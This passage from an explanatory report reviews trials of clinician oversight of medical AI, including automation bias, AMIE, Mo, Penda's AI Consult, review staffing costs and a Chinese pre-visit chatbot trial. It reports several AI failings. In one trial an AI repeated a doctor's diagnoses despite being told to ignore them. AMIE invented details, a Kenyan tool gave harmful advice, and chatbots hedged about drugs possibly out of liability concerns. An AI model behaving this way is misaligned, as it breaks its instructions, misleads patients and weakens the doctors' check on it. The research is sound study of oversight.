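The last column of the table comes from a simple calculation. Suppose the AI is right in a share *p* of cases. With a written explanation, laypeople's accuracy then changes on average by

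13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*)

The net effect on laypeople's accuracy is zero when *p*, the share of cases in which the AI is right, is 21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1), or about 61%. Below that level, laypeople would do better without the AI. An AI that was right half the time would lower their accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and one that was right 90% of the time would raise it by about 10.

The break-even point is almost the same for all four kinds of display. A written explanation increases the benefit of correct AI advice and the harm of wrong advice in about the same proportion, so it is worth having with a good AI system and harmful with a poor one.

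The calculation assumes that people would follow the AI just as readily if it made more mistakes, but those who kept noticing mistakes would probably trust it less, which would reduce the loss. It also counts all wrong answers equally, although dismissing a melanoma is far worse than worrying about a harmless mole, and melanomas made up a much larger share of the pictures than of the moles people worry about at home. Finally, it assumes the laypeople's starting accuracy of about 70%. People who know less have more to gain from the AI and less to lose, so their break-even point would be lower. For these reasons, 61% can't serve as the minimum accuracy for chatbots on other medical questions.

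An average gain also doesn't help the people who get wrong verdicts. At the accuracy in the experiment, each participant received two wrong verdicts. A doctor's review would be valuable if it prevented the losses from these verdicts without reducing the gain from the correct ones.

### Doctors on a harder task

The 153 physicians listed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. The photographs showed 34 skin conditions, and the researchers chose them so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time. The physicians' first choice was correct in 11.5% of cases without AI and about 33% with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

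According to Xu, an expert uses the AI's reasons to check an existing idea, while a layperson uses them to form one. He says in Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and so catches a bad explanation.

Doctors may catch AI errors that patients miss, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so they couldn't fall by 21 points, as the laypeople easily could from about 70%. Some physicians may have replaced their own wrong answers with the AI's wrong answers, which would have left their scores unchanged. Their stable accuracy therefore doesn't show that they noticed the AI's mistakes.

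A comparison with 320 medical students partly avoids this problem, because the students did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave correct answers only on pictures where the AI was right. After adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. It was also about 7 percentage points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease. Columbia DBMI presents this as evidence that people resist bad advice better as they gain clinical experience.

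However, this measure mixes deference with lack of skill. Each physician saw only two or three pictures that the AI got wrong. At an accuracy of 11.5%, roughly three in four physicians who ignored the AI would still get all of those pictures wrong. They would then count as deferential if they got any other pictures right. The students may have scored as more deferential partly because they knew less dermatology.

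The type of explanation mattered less to the physicians. They gained most from the bare verdict (about 26 points) and least from the written explanation (about 18), though this difference could also be due to chance. With written explanations, however, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy much better than it did without AI. That could help them review AI advice, because a doctor who knows she is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague.

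### Doctors with more to lose

The effect of wrong advice is clearer in doctors who perform well to begin with. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but which the researchers had written. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

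| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half of the time, even though the task was part of their daily work. The table compares these results with ratings made after correct suggestions, which may have raised the scores in the middle column, so it probably overstates how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy compared with having no AI.

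*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial that is closer to a patient's question to a chatbot than reading mammograms is. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual sources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. The other half got recommendations in which the researchers had deliberately put errors for three of the six cases.

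Three doctors graded the diagnoses, the evidence cited for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with recommendations that included planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. For the first-choice diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18 points.

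These averages cover all six cases, though only three contained errors. If the sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, where it would have been about 28 points on the main score. On the same assumption, the unadjusted figures imply that physicians still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases, even with the AI's wrong answer available. But a check that misses more than a third of serious errors is unreliable, and these physicians had more training in AI than most.

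The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians do worse with an assistant that is wrong half the time than with none. That error rate is also far higher than a doctor would tolerate for long. Rarer errors would do less damage overall, but each might be harder to catch, because a doctor who has just seen twenty good answers has less reason to check the next one.

Zwaan, Shimizu and the Boston internist Adam Rodman have replied that any wrong advice has this effect, whether it comes from a person or a machine. The trial can't rule this out, because nobody in it received wrong advice from a colleague. If they are right, "automation bias" is a misleading name for what happened, and doctors who use AI may be no more gullible than doctors who listen to each other. Even then, the physician filter depends on the doctor noticing that an answer is wrong, and it fails just as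 badly if she would also have believed a colleague. A widely used model can also mislead far more doctors than a mistaken colleague can, because it can give the same wrong answer to thousands of them.

### Rejecting correct advice

A doctor can also make a good AI answer worse. In the skin experiment, the AI was right in about 80% of cases, but the physicians who used it put the correct diagnosis first in only about 33%. Even if all of those correct diagnoses were in cases where the AI was right, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first in at most about 41% of such cases. They included it among their three choices in at most about 75%. Some of their resistance to wrong advice may therefore have been a general reluctance to follow the AI.

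That caution was partly reasonable, because the researchers had selected the pictures so that the AI would do well. On the full set of test images, the same model averaged only about 48% accuracy on the four main diseases. But that is still four times the physicians' own accuracy, and they would have made more correct diagnoses by copying the AI. The laypeople would have too, since they reached 75.8% with an AI that was right 83.3% of the time.

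A 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues made this problem well known. Physicians with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose written cases significantly better than physicians with conventional resources, but GPT-4 alone did better than both groups, with a median score of 92% compared with 74% for physicians with conventional resources. The usual explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to use the model, and a third of them had never used generative AI. The result is dated because both the model and doctors' habits have since changed, and later trials have been more favorable. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, GPT-4 produced a modest improvement on patient care tasks in one trial, and benefits may be larger when doctors are trained in AI or when the tool is built into their workflow.

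Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested such a design in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, which involved 70 US physicians between December 2024 and January 2025 and used the cases and scoring from the 2024 trial. Rodman and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, were co-authors. The researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a doctor and had every participant paste in the complete case. The system listed its own diagnoses, compared them with the doctor's, and criticized both.

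Some physicians saw the AI's analysis before they answered, and others wrote down their own answers first. These first answers, made with conventional resources, scored 75% on average. After seeing the AI's analysis, the same physicians reached 82%. Those who saw the AI's analysis from the start scored 85%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group. (The 90% in the paper's abstract appears to be the median.)

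The AI mainly prevented very poor answers. It sometimes led doctors to abandon a good decision, but it improved their answers more often. Among the physicians who made their own judgment first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement since 2024, because the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. But only 8% of their physicians were new to generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, and pasting in the whole case avoids the omissions patients made in the Oxford trial. The physicians who judged first also got a second look at each case, which might have improved their scores even without AI. All six cases were written summaries that already included the history, examination and test results.

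### Could doctors make AI worse?

If AI alone already matches doctors who use it, doctors could start adding errors as models improve. Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist, and three co-authors argue this in an August 2026 JAMA essay, which Medical Economics summarizes in *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They write that once AI is consistently better than people at a task, keeping humans in the loop to correct errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

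A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that combining people with AI improved results when people alone did better than the AI. When the AI alone did better, adding a person lowered performance compared with the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone.

As in the five-term model in the second section, a more accurate AI system leaves doctors fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that they could mistakenly change. Emanuel and his co-authors suggest that doctors will change some of these right answers because people, especially experts, tend to distrust an algorithm's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. They also warn that doctors lose skills they no longer practice, which researchers have seen among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. If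 this happens widely, doctors will become worse at catching AI errors the longer they rely on AI.

The essay's examples of superior AI are less convincing than its argument about combining AI and doctors. A Microsoft system correctly diagnosed difficult cases about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Physicians rated Google's AMIE above doctors at taking a history, but the patients were simulated. The essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulations and that language models remain unpredictable under deliberate attack. Two of its authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

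Like the five-term model, average accuracy treats all errors alike. A doctor who makes ten good answers slightly worse and stops one fatal mistake lowers the average score but may save a life. The most important question about the filter is whether doctors do this, and a percentage of correct diagnoses doesn't show it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI reduced the number of very poor answers from doctors, but a test of the filter would have to measure how often doctors stop the AI's worst answers.

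Both large US physicians' organizations that Medical Economics cites take the opposite position from the essay. The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist a physician's judgment. The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, says AI should "complement and not supplant" the decisions of physicians and other clinicians. These positions concern who should decide and rest partly on accountability, so a better diagnostic score for AI would not refute them. But if they also imply that a doctor's involvement always makes AI safer, the experiments don't support that.

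### When a review is likely to catch an error

The mammogram study shows that experience helps, but it has to be experience with the disease in question. In the skin experiment, AI did better than people when the signs of a disease were subtle, and people did better when the symptoms were atypical or the picture contained something irrelevant. Reviewers therefore probably do best to focus on cases that don't fit the usual pattern. The participants who deferred most to the AI also did worst without it. Xu and colleagues' measure of deference exaggerates this link, but it makes sense that the people who most need help are least able to tell when it is wrong.

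Many researchers also recommend that doctors form their own opinion before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues found that showing the AI's answer first raised the share of laypeople who tended to defer to it by about 8 points, which could be chance. Among physicians, the share rose by 19 points when the answer came with a written explanation. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did no worse overall than those who saw it second, and they scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

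These results are compatible if the AI is usually right. Seeing its answer first makes doctors follow it more, which improves their average accuracy but makes the AI's errors harder to catch. A hospital that wants better diagnoses overall could reasonably show doctors the AI's answer first. If the purpose of the review is to catch the AI's errors, it is probably safer for doctors to judge the case first.

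The doctor also has to keep her opinion from the AI until it has answered, because the AI may otherwise repeat her opinion instead of giving an independent one. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases and found that the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. The AI did this even though the researchers had instructed it to ignore the doctor's answers.

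A doctor who checks AI answers for patients usually receives the question with the AI's answer attached, which makes errors harder to catch. To judge independently, she would have to form her own opinion before reading the answer. Among the physicians who followed the instructions in Everett and colleagues' trial, those who judged first spent about a minute and a half longer on each case than those who saw the AI's analysis first. At that rate, a doctor who reviewed 30 answers a day would need about 46 extra minutes.

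Even the faster group spent more than 10 minutes on each case, and Qazi and colleagues allowed more than 12. A doctor who approves chatbot answers between appointments is unlikely to have that long. None of these trials tested reviewers who had only one minute, but they seem unlikely to catch more errors.

Access to the patient may matter most, but it is the factor on which the experiments provide the least evidence. The skin pictures came without the patient's age or history, and nobody could touch the skin or ask how long the rash had been there. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that supports referrals to specialists. The doctors in it saw real patients, and their notes showed no sign that they had copied the chatbot's assessments. They may have exercised independent judgment, or they may have just ignored the chatbot.

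One physician in Everett and colleagues' trial noticed that the AI had attributed a fever to a patient whose recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The physician could catch this because the case description included the temperature. If a patient at home types only that she feels feverish, a doctor who reads the exchange has no temperature to check and will have to call her and ask.

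## What has clinician-supervised AI achieved with real patients?

Patients have mostly liked supervised AI, and the clinicians watching it have rarely had to step in. Doctors in Boston watched 100 patients chat with Google's AMIE and stopped none of the conversations. Doctors supervising a French insurer's chatbot hid 3 of its 1,265 messages. Both studies were too small to show how often supervision prevents serious harm. Clinicians in Nairobi made fewer errors when an AI system checked their decisions, but their patients were not significantly more likely to feel better a week later.

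### What each kind of supervision can stop

In the strictest arrangement, a clinician watches the conversation live and can stop it. She reads each message when the patient does, so she can't prevent the patient from seeing a mistake, but she can correct it before the patient acts on it. She may also notice and ask a question the AI should have asked, while the patient is still there.

A clinician can instead check each reply. If she approves it before the patient sees it, no unchecked advice gets through, but the patient has to wait for every reply. If she checks it afterwards, the patient gets an instant answer, but a wrong answer stays on the screen until she reviews it.

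In another design, the AI takes the patient's history but gives its diagnosis and plan only to a doctor, who decides what to tell the patient. This takes less of the doctor's attention than live supervision but gives the doctor more control over advice, because the patient gets none until the doctor approves it. The drawback is that patients have to wait. Unless the system makes an exception for emergencies, a patient who should go to the hospital immediately may not be told until a doctor opens her case.

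In the loosest form of supervision, a clinician reviews the advice after the patient has received it. A clinician who reads transcripts the next day, as in the overnight service that Shpiner proposed, can correct errors that do harm slowly. One who only signs prescriptions can stop a dangerous drug but not a false reassurance, because a patient who is wrongly told to stay at home doesn't need a prescription.

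Some companies combine these designs. At K Health's virtual clinic, a chatbot interviews patients and suggests diagnoses and treatments. According to *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), licensed clinicians then review the transcript and deal with the patient themselves, and K Health issues no prescription without a physician's explicit review.

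### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested live supervision at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study, and Adam Rodman helped lead it.

A hundred adults completed a text chat with AMIE, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about the patient's symptoms, summarized the answers so the patient could correct them, then listed possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinic sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see the patient.

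Seven internists took turns supervising, following the patient's screen over a video call with their own camera and microphone off. They were to stop the chat if they saw a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the AI, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. Afterwards they spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

No supervisor stopped a conversation, but supervisors stepped in to add something on three occasions. On the first, a supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency. On another, a supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and on the third, a supervisor corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Gaps in triage can be dangerous, and the count of stopped conversations doesn't include the two that supervisors filled here.

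Zero stops in 100 conversations also doesn't rule out a fairly high risk. If 3 percent of such conversations needed stopping, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 100. The patients were also at lower risk than average, because clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. The study therefore can't show whether AMIE would send the woman with the headache to the hospital. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them less likely to argue with AMIE or test its limits.

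### How AMIE compared with the clinicians

Ninety-eight of the patients kept their appointments. Eight weeks later, three internists who hadn't seen AMIE's output worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 90 percent of cases. It was among the first three suggestions in 75 percent and first in 56 percent.

This agreement may overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the "final" diagnosis was a clinician's judgment. Many of the clinicians had read AMIE's list first, which may have influenced their judgment.

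The researchers also had physicians rate AMIE's diagnoses and plans alongside the clinicians', without telling them which were which. The raters found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they considered the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The similar ratings are a good result for AMIE, because the clinicians could examine patients, read their records and often consult AMIE's transcript. They don't establish that AMIE is equally safe, though. A study of 98 patients would probably miss a danger that occurs in one plan out of 200. Nobody acted on AMIE's full treatment plans, because the researchers withheld them from patients and clinicians.

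Patients' attitudes toward AI improved after the chat and stayed higher after the appointment. Most would have been happy to use AMIE again, but fewer than half thought it seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. In interviews, patients said it helped them organize their thoughts before a short visit.

Clinicians who had read the transcript or summary found it helpful in 75 percent of the surveys they returned. In 57 percent, they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did during the visit. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these changes made care better or worse. In about a quarter of all returned surveys, the clinician hadn't had a chance to read the material, so a review that depends on busy clinicians opening an email will sometimes not happen.

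### Advice withheld until a doctor approves it

The earlier AMIE study by Vedadi and colleagues tested the design in which the AI does not give advice directly to the patient. It used actors and 60 invented cases, so it provides no evidence about real patients, but it measured the supervising doctor's contribution more closely than the Boston study did.

This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. A second AI component read every message before the actor saw it and tried to rewrite any that contained a personal diagnosis or recommendation. When an actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities. After the interview, AMIE wrote a medical note and drafted a message to the patient. An experienced primary care doctor could edit both, approve the message, or ask for a follow-up consultation.

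Raters judged that AMIE withheld individual advice throughout the conversation in 90 percent of cases, and none of the exceptions was clear-cut. AMIE covered 64 percent of the warning symptoms listed for each case. The less experienced doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who did the same task under the same restrictions covered fewer, but the supervising doctor still received a note from AMIE based on an incomplete interview.

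The supervising doctors approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases. In half the cases, they saw a clinically significant reason to change the plan, often to add a test or more urgent care. They also reliably corrected details that AMIE had made up or misstated.

However, independent physicians found that the edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 cases and made it worse in 13. Edits tended to improve the follow-up plan but worsen the choice of tests. In 43 percent of cases, the independent physicians thought the doctor had not edited the message appropriately. They were judging quality, and most of the changes probably would not have harmed anyone. Still, the doctors spoiled some good answers, which is what *n* stands for in the model from the second section.

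Vedadi and colleagues give reasons not to blame the doctors too quickly. The doctors had no training in this kind of review and couldn't call the patient to ask a question. The independent physicians may also have disagreed with them about what a good note should contain, especially when an AI had written an unusually long one.

Review took about 60 percent as long as a full text consultation had taken doctors in an earlier AMIE study. At that rate, a doctor could review five cases in the time it takes to see three patients by text, which would shorten a queue but not come close to removing it. The doctors also found reviewing tiring, partly because AMIE's notes were so long.

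### Mo and Therabot

In 2024 Alan, a French health insurer, added the chatbot Mo to a service that already let members text a doctor. Mo combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-week trial of Mo that autumn. Alan paid for the study and employed most of the researchers.

Mo's replies went straight to the patient. A general practitioner (GP) had to rate each one within 15 minutes, and could hide it or take over the conversation at any time. At the end, the GP reviewed the whole exchange and wrote to the patient to confirm or add to Mo's advice.

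The system excluded 41 percent of 1,566 conversations because they involved insurance or administration, or showed signs of mental distress. Alan then offered Mo to a random half of the remaining patients. Of those who responded to the offer, 81 percent accepted, and 298 patients completed a conversation.

| | Patients offered Mo | Patients with a GP only |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.58 | 4.42 |
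| Clarity (out of 4) | 3.73 | 3.62 |
| Trust (out of 4) | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Empathy (out of 4) | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Typical wait for a reply | 12 seconds | almost 5 minutes |

The differences in satisfaction and clarity were statistically significant but small, and only about a fifth of patients gave ratings. Patients without Mo typically waited less than five minutes for a doctor's reply, so the trial can't show what such a chatbot would do for people who wait weeks.

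The GPs rated 45 of Mo's messages as poor and hid 3 others. They considered 95 percent of the completed conversations good or excellent and none dangerous overall, though one contained a potentially dangerous inaccuracy. Lizée and colleagues say that the hidden messages did no harm. But the supervising GPs also did the grading, so any error they overlooked would have counted as a good answer. The automation bias trials in section five give some reason to expect such oversights.

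The 15-minute limit is also long compared with the conversations. Mo replied within seconds, patients typically answered in about a minute, and Mo sent around four messages per patient. At that pace, a conversation would last five or six minutes, so a GP who took the full 15 minutes would read Mo's first message after the conversation had ended. The GPs may well have been faster than the rule required, and the final check would still correct most mistakes before they mattered, but it might come too late for someone who needed an ambulance.

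Therabot, a mental health chatbot, is supervised in a similar way. Brodeur and colleagues report that staff monitor all its replies and contact the patient if a reply is inappropriate or there is an immediate safety concern. They describe the rates of intervention in the Therabot and Mo studies as low. Clinicians can take over a Therabot conversation within minutes. That delay matters more for a suicidal patient than for most of Mo's users, and Alan avoided the problem by switching Mo off in psychological emergencies.

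### AI that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the AI checks the clinician's work. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the electronic record during a visit and warns the clinician about possible mistakes. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one comes with advice that the clinician can ignore. A red one opens a warning that she has to acknowledge before continuing, though she still makes every decision.

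*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly assigned about half of its clinicians to use the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Independent physicians then graded the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

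Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29 percent of visits with the tool and 35 percent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 and 57 percent. The graders who identified these errors often disagreed about what counted as a treatment error. They also saw only the written record, and because the tool encouraged longer notes, some of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care.

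The improvement depended on getting clinicians to respond to the warnings. In the first month, they left red warnings unresolved almost as often as clinicians who couldn't see them. Penda then coached its clinicians, appointed colleagues to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20 percent, compared with 40 percent in the group without the tool. The clinicians also began to trigger fewer red warnings, which suggests they were learning from the tool. This contrasts with the fear that relying on AI erodes doctors' skills, although a few months is a short time to judge.

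Recovery differed little between the two groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60 percent of patients gave no answer, and the study was too small to detect a difference that small. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so a real reduction in errors may be hard to see in such a survey.

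Korom and colleagues judged that two deaths might have been preventable if the clinicians had seen AI Consult's warnings and followed them. One patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, was in the group without the tool, where AI Consult ran in the background without showing clinicians its warnings. The hidden warnings had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other patient, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen, was in the AI group. Red warnings had recommended giving oxygen, but the clinician may never have seen them because the display was unreliable in the first weeks.

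Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and AI Consult's advice had not actively caused harm in any of them. But such reports only cover problems that somebody noticed. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of an AI tool in sixteen Kenyan primary care clinics, possibly Penda's, since Penda also has 16. The tool gave actively harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent of visits, most often about medication, and clinicians followed them at least partly in 59 percent of those cases. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. These clinicians caught about 41 percent of the harmful advice, well below the 70 percent assumed in the earlier model. A tool that introduces some errors can still reduce errors overall.

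OpenAI paid for the Penda study, made the model, chose the physicians who graded the visits, and took part in the analysis and writing. Random assignment and blind grading limit how much this could have affected the results, but an independent repetition would be more convincing, especially one large enough to measure patients' health. The median visit was about a quarter longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

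### The cost of reviewing a million conversations

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. If *N* is the number of conversations a day and *m* the minutes a clinician spends on each, then

clinician hours a day = *N* · *m* / 60

For a million conversations a day, this gives:

| Minutes per review | Clinician hours a day | Clinicians needed on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
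| 1 | 16,700 | 2,100 |
| 5 | 83,300 | 10,400 |
| 10 | 166,700 | 20,800 |

The last column is the number of clinicians needed on duty if they review without a break. If each works five days a week, a service that runs every day needs 40 percent more clinicians, or about 14,600 at five minutes per review. Ten minutes per review is close to the time physicians spent on each written case in Everett and colleagues' trial.

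A million is also small compared with the 40 million people who, by OpenAI's count, ask ChatGPT about health every day. If each of them had one conversation and each review took five minutes, the reviews would occupy more than 400,000 clinicians a day. Many of those conversations would need no review, but reviewing even a tenth of them would require about 42,000 clinicians. Live supervision, as in Boston, would require far more clinicians because it occupies a doctor for the whole conversation.

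Clinicians can save time by reviewing only the conversations that seem risky. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, takes a similar approach. It passes questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. If a system sent clinicians 5 percent of a million conversations, and each took five minutes to review, about 520 clinicians could handle them in an eight-hour shift.

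The system would then have to pick the right 5 percent of conversations for a clinician to read. It could easily flag a patient who mentions crushing chest pain. But if the woman with migraine doesn't mention that her headache started suddenly, her conversation will look routine, and no clinician will read it.

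## What changes when patients ask a chatbot and then see a doctor?

Doctors make slightly different decisions when their patients can ask a chatbot first. In a large experiment at a Chinese hospital, doctors prescribed medicines less often and ordered tests more often for patients who had access to a chatbot before the visit. Both changes matched the slant of the chatbot's advice. The doctors still made every decision, but what their patients had read influenced them. The researchers found no sign of short-term harm, though they had little data on patients' health, and they don't claim patients were better off.

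### A link before the appointment

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which ran from June 2 to July 3, 2025, at a large public hospital in Sichuan province. Patients there book specialists directly, without a family doctor to guide them, and the average visit lasts about nine minutes. Many of the patients were farmers, and the researchers expected few of them to know much about AI.

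The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomized in two steps. First, they randomly assigned 117 of the 179 doctors who saw outpatients during the experiment to see some patients with chatbot access, and the other 62 to see none. Then, whenever an adult booked online with one of the 117 doctors, they randomized whether the patient got a link to the chatbot. This produced 5,828 completed visits with access and 5,838 without it, all to the same doctors, so a difference between them shows the effect of offering the chatbot. The researchers used the 6,010 visits to the other 62 doctors to test whether doctors who met chatbot users also began to treat their other patients differently.

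A startup built the chatbot on an unnamed general-purpose language model. Patients typically got the link about a day before the visit. They could describe their symptoms and ask questions, and they saw an on-screen reminder that treatment decisions were up to the doctor. Patients used the chatbot before only 998 visits, or 17 percent of the visits for which they had access. Users were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital than non-users.

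### Caution about medicines but not about tests

Most conversations had one message and one reply. In two-thirds of the messages, patients described symptoms and asked what was causing them. Patients brought up medicines (other than antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine) in 11 percent of messages and tests in 9 percent, but each topic came up in almost 60 percent of the chatbot's replies. So patients hadn't asked for most of the information they read about medicines and tests.

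The researchers used GPT-4o to classify what the chatbot wrote about each topic:

| Topic of the reply | Recommended without any caution | Included a caution |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 94.5% | 3.3% |
| Antibiotics | 7.8% | 87.6% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 3.8% | 90.8% |
| Other medicines | 19.1% | 69.7% |

GPT-4o counted a reply as recommending tests even if it only listed them and what they were for, so the 94.5 percent doesn't mean that the chatbot kept urging patients to get tested. But the contrast with medicines is too large for that rule alone to explain.

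Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast largely to developers' fear of legal liability. Someone may sue the company if its chatbot recommends a drug and the patient has a bad reaction, but the patient or the health system pays if the chatbot recommends an unnecessary blood test. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an aim. OpenAI also tells users not to seek "tailored advice" from its services without consulting a licensed professional (Ruprecht, 2026, *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots*).

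The researchers sent patients' opening messages to six well-known models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to see whether other chatbots had the same slant. All six recommended tests without caution in 92 to 99 percent of mentions, but the range for medicines was 10 to 56 percent. Chen and colleagues argue that caution based only on medical evidence wouldn't vary so much between companies, so it must partly reflect how each company designed its model.

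That is a good argument that design matters, but it doesn't show that liability was the motive. Companies also have a medical reason to be more careful about drugs. A patient can take leftover antibiotics without asking anyone, but usually needs a doctor to order a scan. Some of the variation comes from wording. GPT-4o, which had one of the highest rates, often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" something, and the classification counted this as a plain recommendation.

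### Fewer prescriptions and more tests

The main results are intention-to-treat effects, as in the Oxford trial. The last column estimates the effect on patients who did use the chatbot.

| | Average share of visits | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any medicine prescribed | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine prescribed | 18% | −2.2 points | −13 points |
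| Antibiotics prescribed | 13% | −1.5 points | −9 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 points | −7 points |

Total spending, which averaged 206 yuan per visit, didn't measurably change. Patients' bills fell by about 7 yuan for medicines and rose by about 6 yuan for tests, although the rise for tests could be due to chance.

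The estimates for users are larger because only 17 in every 100 patients with access used the chatbot. Offering it to 100 patients led to 4.6 fewer visits with a prescription. If the offer made no difference to the 83 who ignored it, the whole reduction must have come from the other 17:

effect on users = effect of the offer / share who used it = −4.6 / 0.17 ≈ −27 points

Dividing by 0.17 multiplies the effect by almost six, although Chen and colleagues describe the estimates for users as roughly five times larger. The estimates apply only to patients who use a chatbot when a hospital offers one. They would be too high if the offer affected people who never opened the chatbot. For example, the hospital's separate message encouraging patients to use it might have led some of them to prepare in other ways.

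The effects on users look surprisingly large, given that most of them sent the chatbot only one message. The chatbot mentioned traditional Chinese medicine in only 11 percent of its replies, yet users' chance of getting a prescription for it fell by an estimated 13 percentage points. If the cautions about traditional medicine caused the whole drop, they must have kept nearly every patient who read one from getting a prescription. More likely, the chatbot's warnings about drugs in general also had an effect, or the true effect is smaller than 13 points. The statistical uncertainty ranges from about 5 to 21 points.

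### Doctors who listened more changed more

After the experiment, the researchers asked the doctors how they felt about patients' own medical knowledge and about their own authority. The effect of offering the chatbot depended a lot on the answers:

| Doctor's view | Change in visits with a prescription | Change in visits with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Finds knowledge patients get elsewhere "very helpful" | −10.4 points | +9.4 points |
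| Finds it less helpful | −3.5 points | +0.7 points |
| Strongly agrees that patients should closely follow the doctor's recommendations | −3.2 points | +1.5 points |
| Agrees less strongly or disagrees | −6.8 points | +4.6 points |

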